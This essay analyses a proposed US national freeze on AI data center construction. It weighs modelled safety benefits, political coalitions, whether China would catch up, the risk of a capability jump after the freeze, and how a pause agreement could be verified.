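The benefit of the delay would depend on how developers used it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that puts half of its compute into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If it put all of its compute into safety research, the risk of catastrophe from a given model would halve every 2.9 months, so a year of such work would reduce the monthly risk by a factor of about 18. These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than on measurements. A construction freeze doesn't require a developer to move any compute into safety research, so the benefit would probably be much smaller.

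Gan also distinguishes the danger of developing a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one. A slowdown doesn't by itself reduce the danger from development, and it increases the danger from use because each model stays at the frontier for longer. The extra time therefore has to produce enough safety research or new regulation to offset that increase.

As Gan describes them, the AI Futures Project's options for slowing a developer all concern how the developer uses its compute or how much risk it takes. They include requiring it to reserve minimum shares of its compute for safety research and for customers, and limiting the risk it takes each month. None of the options stops companies from building data centers.

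### Whether a freeze builds support for AI safety

Supporters also argue that a first ban with a stated purpose could make later, better-targeted limits easier to pass, and that politicians willing to stop construction might also be willing to restrict dangerous training. But a successful moratorium might show that the public already wants limits on AI without making those limits any more likely.

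Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that the movement is mainly opposition to local construction. In one statement about his proposal, Sanders raised the environment and electricity costs first and AI safety last. He also cited Denver's moratorium as support, although Denver's concerns were land use and electricity. Asterisk adds that ordinary cloud data centers can have the physical features that the bill uses to define AI data centers.

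This criticism applies less well to the bill itself. Only one of its 16 findings is about the size and power use of a data center, and the rest are about what AI might do or calls to regulate or pause it. But the bill's supporters in Congress often give local reasons. At a November press conference hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were raising costs, straining the grid and polluting air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Representative Jim McGovern, however, accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI."

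Critics within the AI safety community worry about relying on environmental claims they consider weak, such as those about water. Ruddock cites a forecast that American data centers could use as much water as 10 million Americans by the end of the decade. That is about 3 percent of the population, a modest share. In Newton County, Georgia, however, Meta reportedly accounts for about 10 percent of daily water use. Water use can therefore be a reasonable complaint in one county but a poor argument for a national freeze. If voters come to see AI safety as part of the same partisan campaign, Republicans may reject rules they would otherwise have supported.

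Hawley's position suggests that a freeze needn't be partisan. But developers can satisfy local complaints without reducing compute, which is a more serious problem for AI safety than partisanship. Hawley also cosponsored a bill that would require data centers to have their own power source, so that they don't raise other customers' bills. If developers solved the problems of bills, water and noise, much of the coalition would have no reason to oppose data centers, and people worried about superintelligence would lose most of their allies.

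Some of the criticism comes from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is supposed to prevent. A moratorium could do this by making existing data centers more valuable and preventing new companies from building their own. Regulators would then have fewer but more powerful companies to watch.

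Supporters of restraint don't have to support every version of it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can help, but that the drawbacks of the options actually available can outweigh their benefits.

### Whether rivals would catch up

The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares a moratorium to the decline of nuclear construction in the United States. China now has 61 reactors operating and 39 under construction, while American capacity has stalled for decades. The article also repeats the disputed claim about half of the data centers planned for 2026.

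Local moratoria are far too small to let China catch up, but a national freeze could be large enough. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China and stops adding any. China would match it in about two years if its compute grew 2.2-fold a year, or in 16 months at 3.3-fold. China's compute might not grow that fast, because the country is short of advanced chips and the bill's export ban would cut off American ones.

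A rival that caught up with the United States in compute wouldn't necessarily have equally capable AI. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier stopped advancing. Under a construction freeze, American researchers would keep improving their models with existing chips, so catching up should take longer.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that slowing down unilaterally may not work in a competitive environment. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing AI, but both said they would support it if other countries slowed down too. An export ban doesn't meet that condition, because China can continue developing AI with its own chips.

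### Whether progress would jump afterward

Another objection is that when a freeze ends, developers might have better algorithms and stored chips, and could make several years' progress in a few months. People in AI safety call this a capability overhang. Such rapid progress would leave less time to notice that a new model was dangerous.

Gan's model shows how waiting can leave a developer with spare compute. If a developer postpones its research by τ months while its compute grows at a monthly rate G, it can later repeat the planned research with a smaller share of its chips:

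share needed = original share × e^(−Gτ)

If compute doubles every six months and the developer waits a year, the share falls from one half to one eighth. Gan proposes that the developer use the spare chips for safety research, but without a rule requiring this, the developer could use them to move faster.

This is a model of a pause in research while construction continues. A construction freeze would work differently.

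| | Research pauses, construction continues | Construction stops, research continues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute during the pause | Keeps growing | Stays roughly level |
| Algorithms during the pause | Improve slowly, if at all | Keep improving |
| Source of a later jump | Chips already installed | Stored chips, prepared sites and better algorithms |
| Limit on the speed of the jump | How quickly researchers can use the chips | How quickly companies can finish buildings |

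After a one-year construction freeze, compute would more likely resume growing at about its old rate from a lower level than return quickly to its original path. Suppose compute would normally grow 3.3-fold a year. To return to that path within six months of the freeze ending, it would have to grow sixfold in those six months, instead of the usual 1.8-fold. That jump would be dangerous for anyone who wants time to test each new model. It seems unlikely, though, because construction usually takes 18 to 24 months and the bill would also have stopped work on unfinished buildings. Chipmakers that couldn't sell their products at home or abroad would probably cut production as well.

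Better algorithms are harder to dismiss as a cause of a jump after a freeze. If they kept improving threefold a year, each new chip installed after a one-year freeze would do as much work as three of the same chips did before the freeze.

A limit on construction could be useful under an international agreement to pause AI research. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during such a pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less time to reach the level at which frontier development stopped. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply compute almost 400 times in five years. The two governments could reduce this risk by also stopping data center construction, and large building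 sites are among the easier things to check by satellite.
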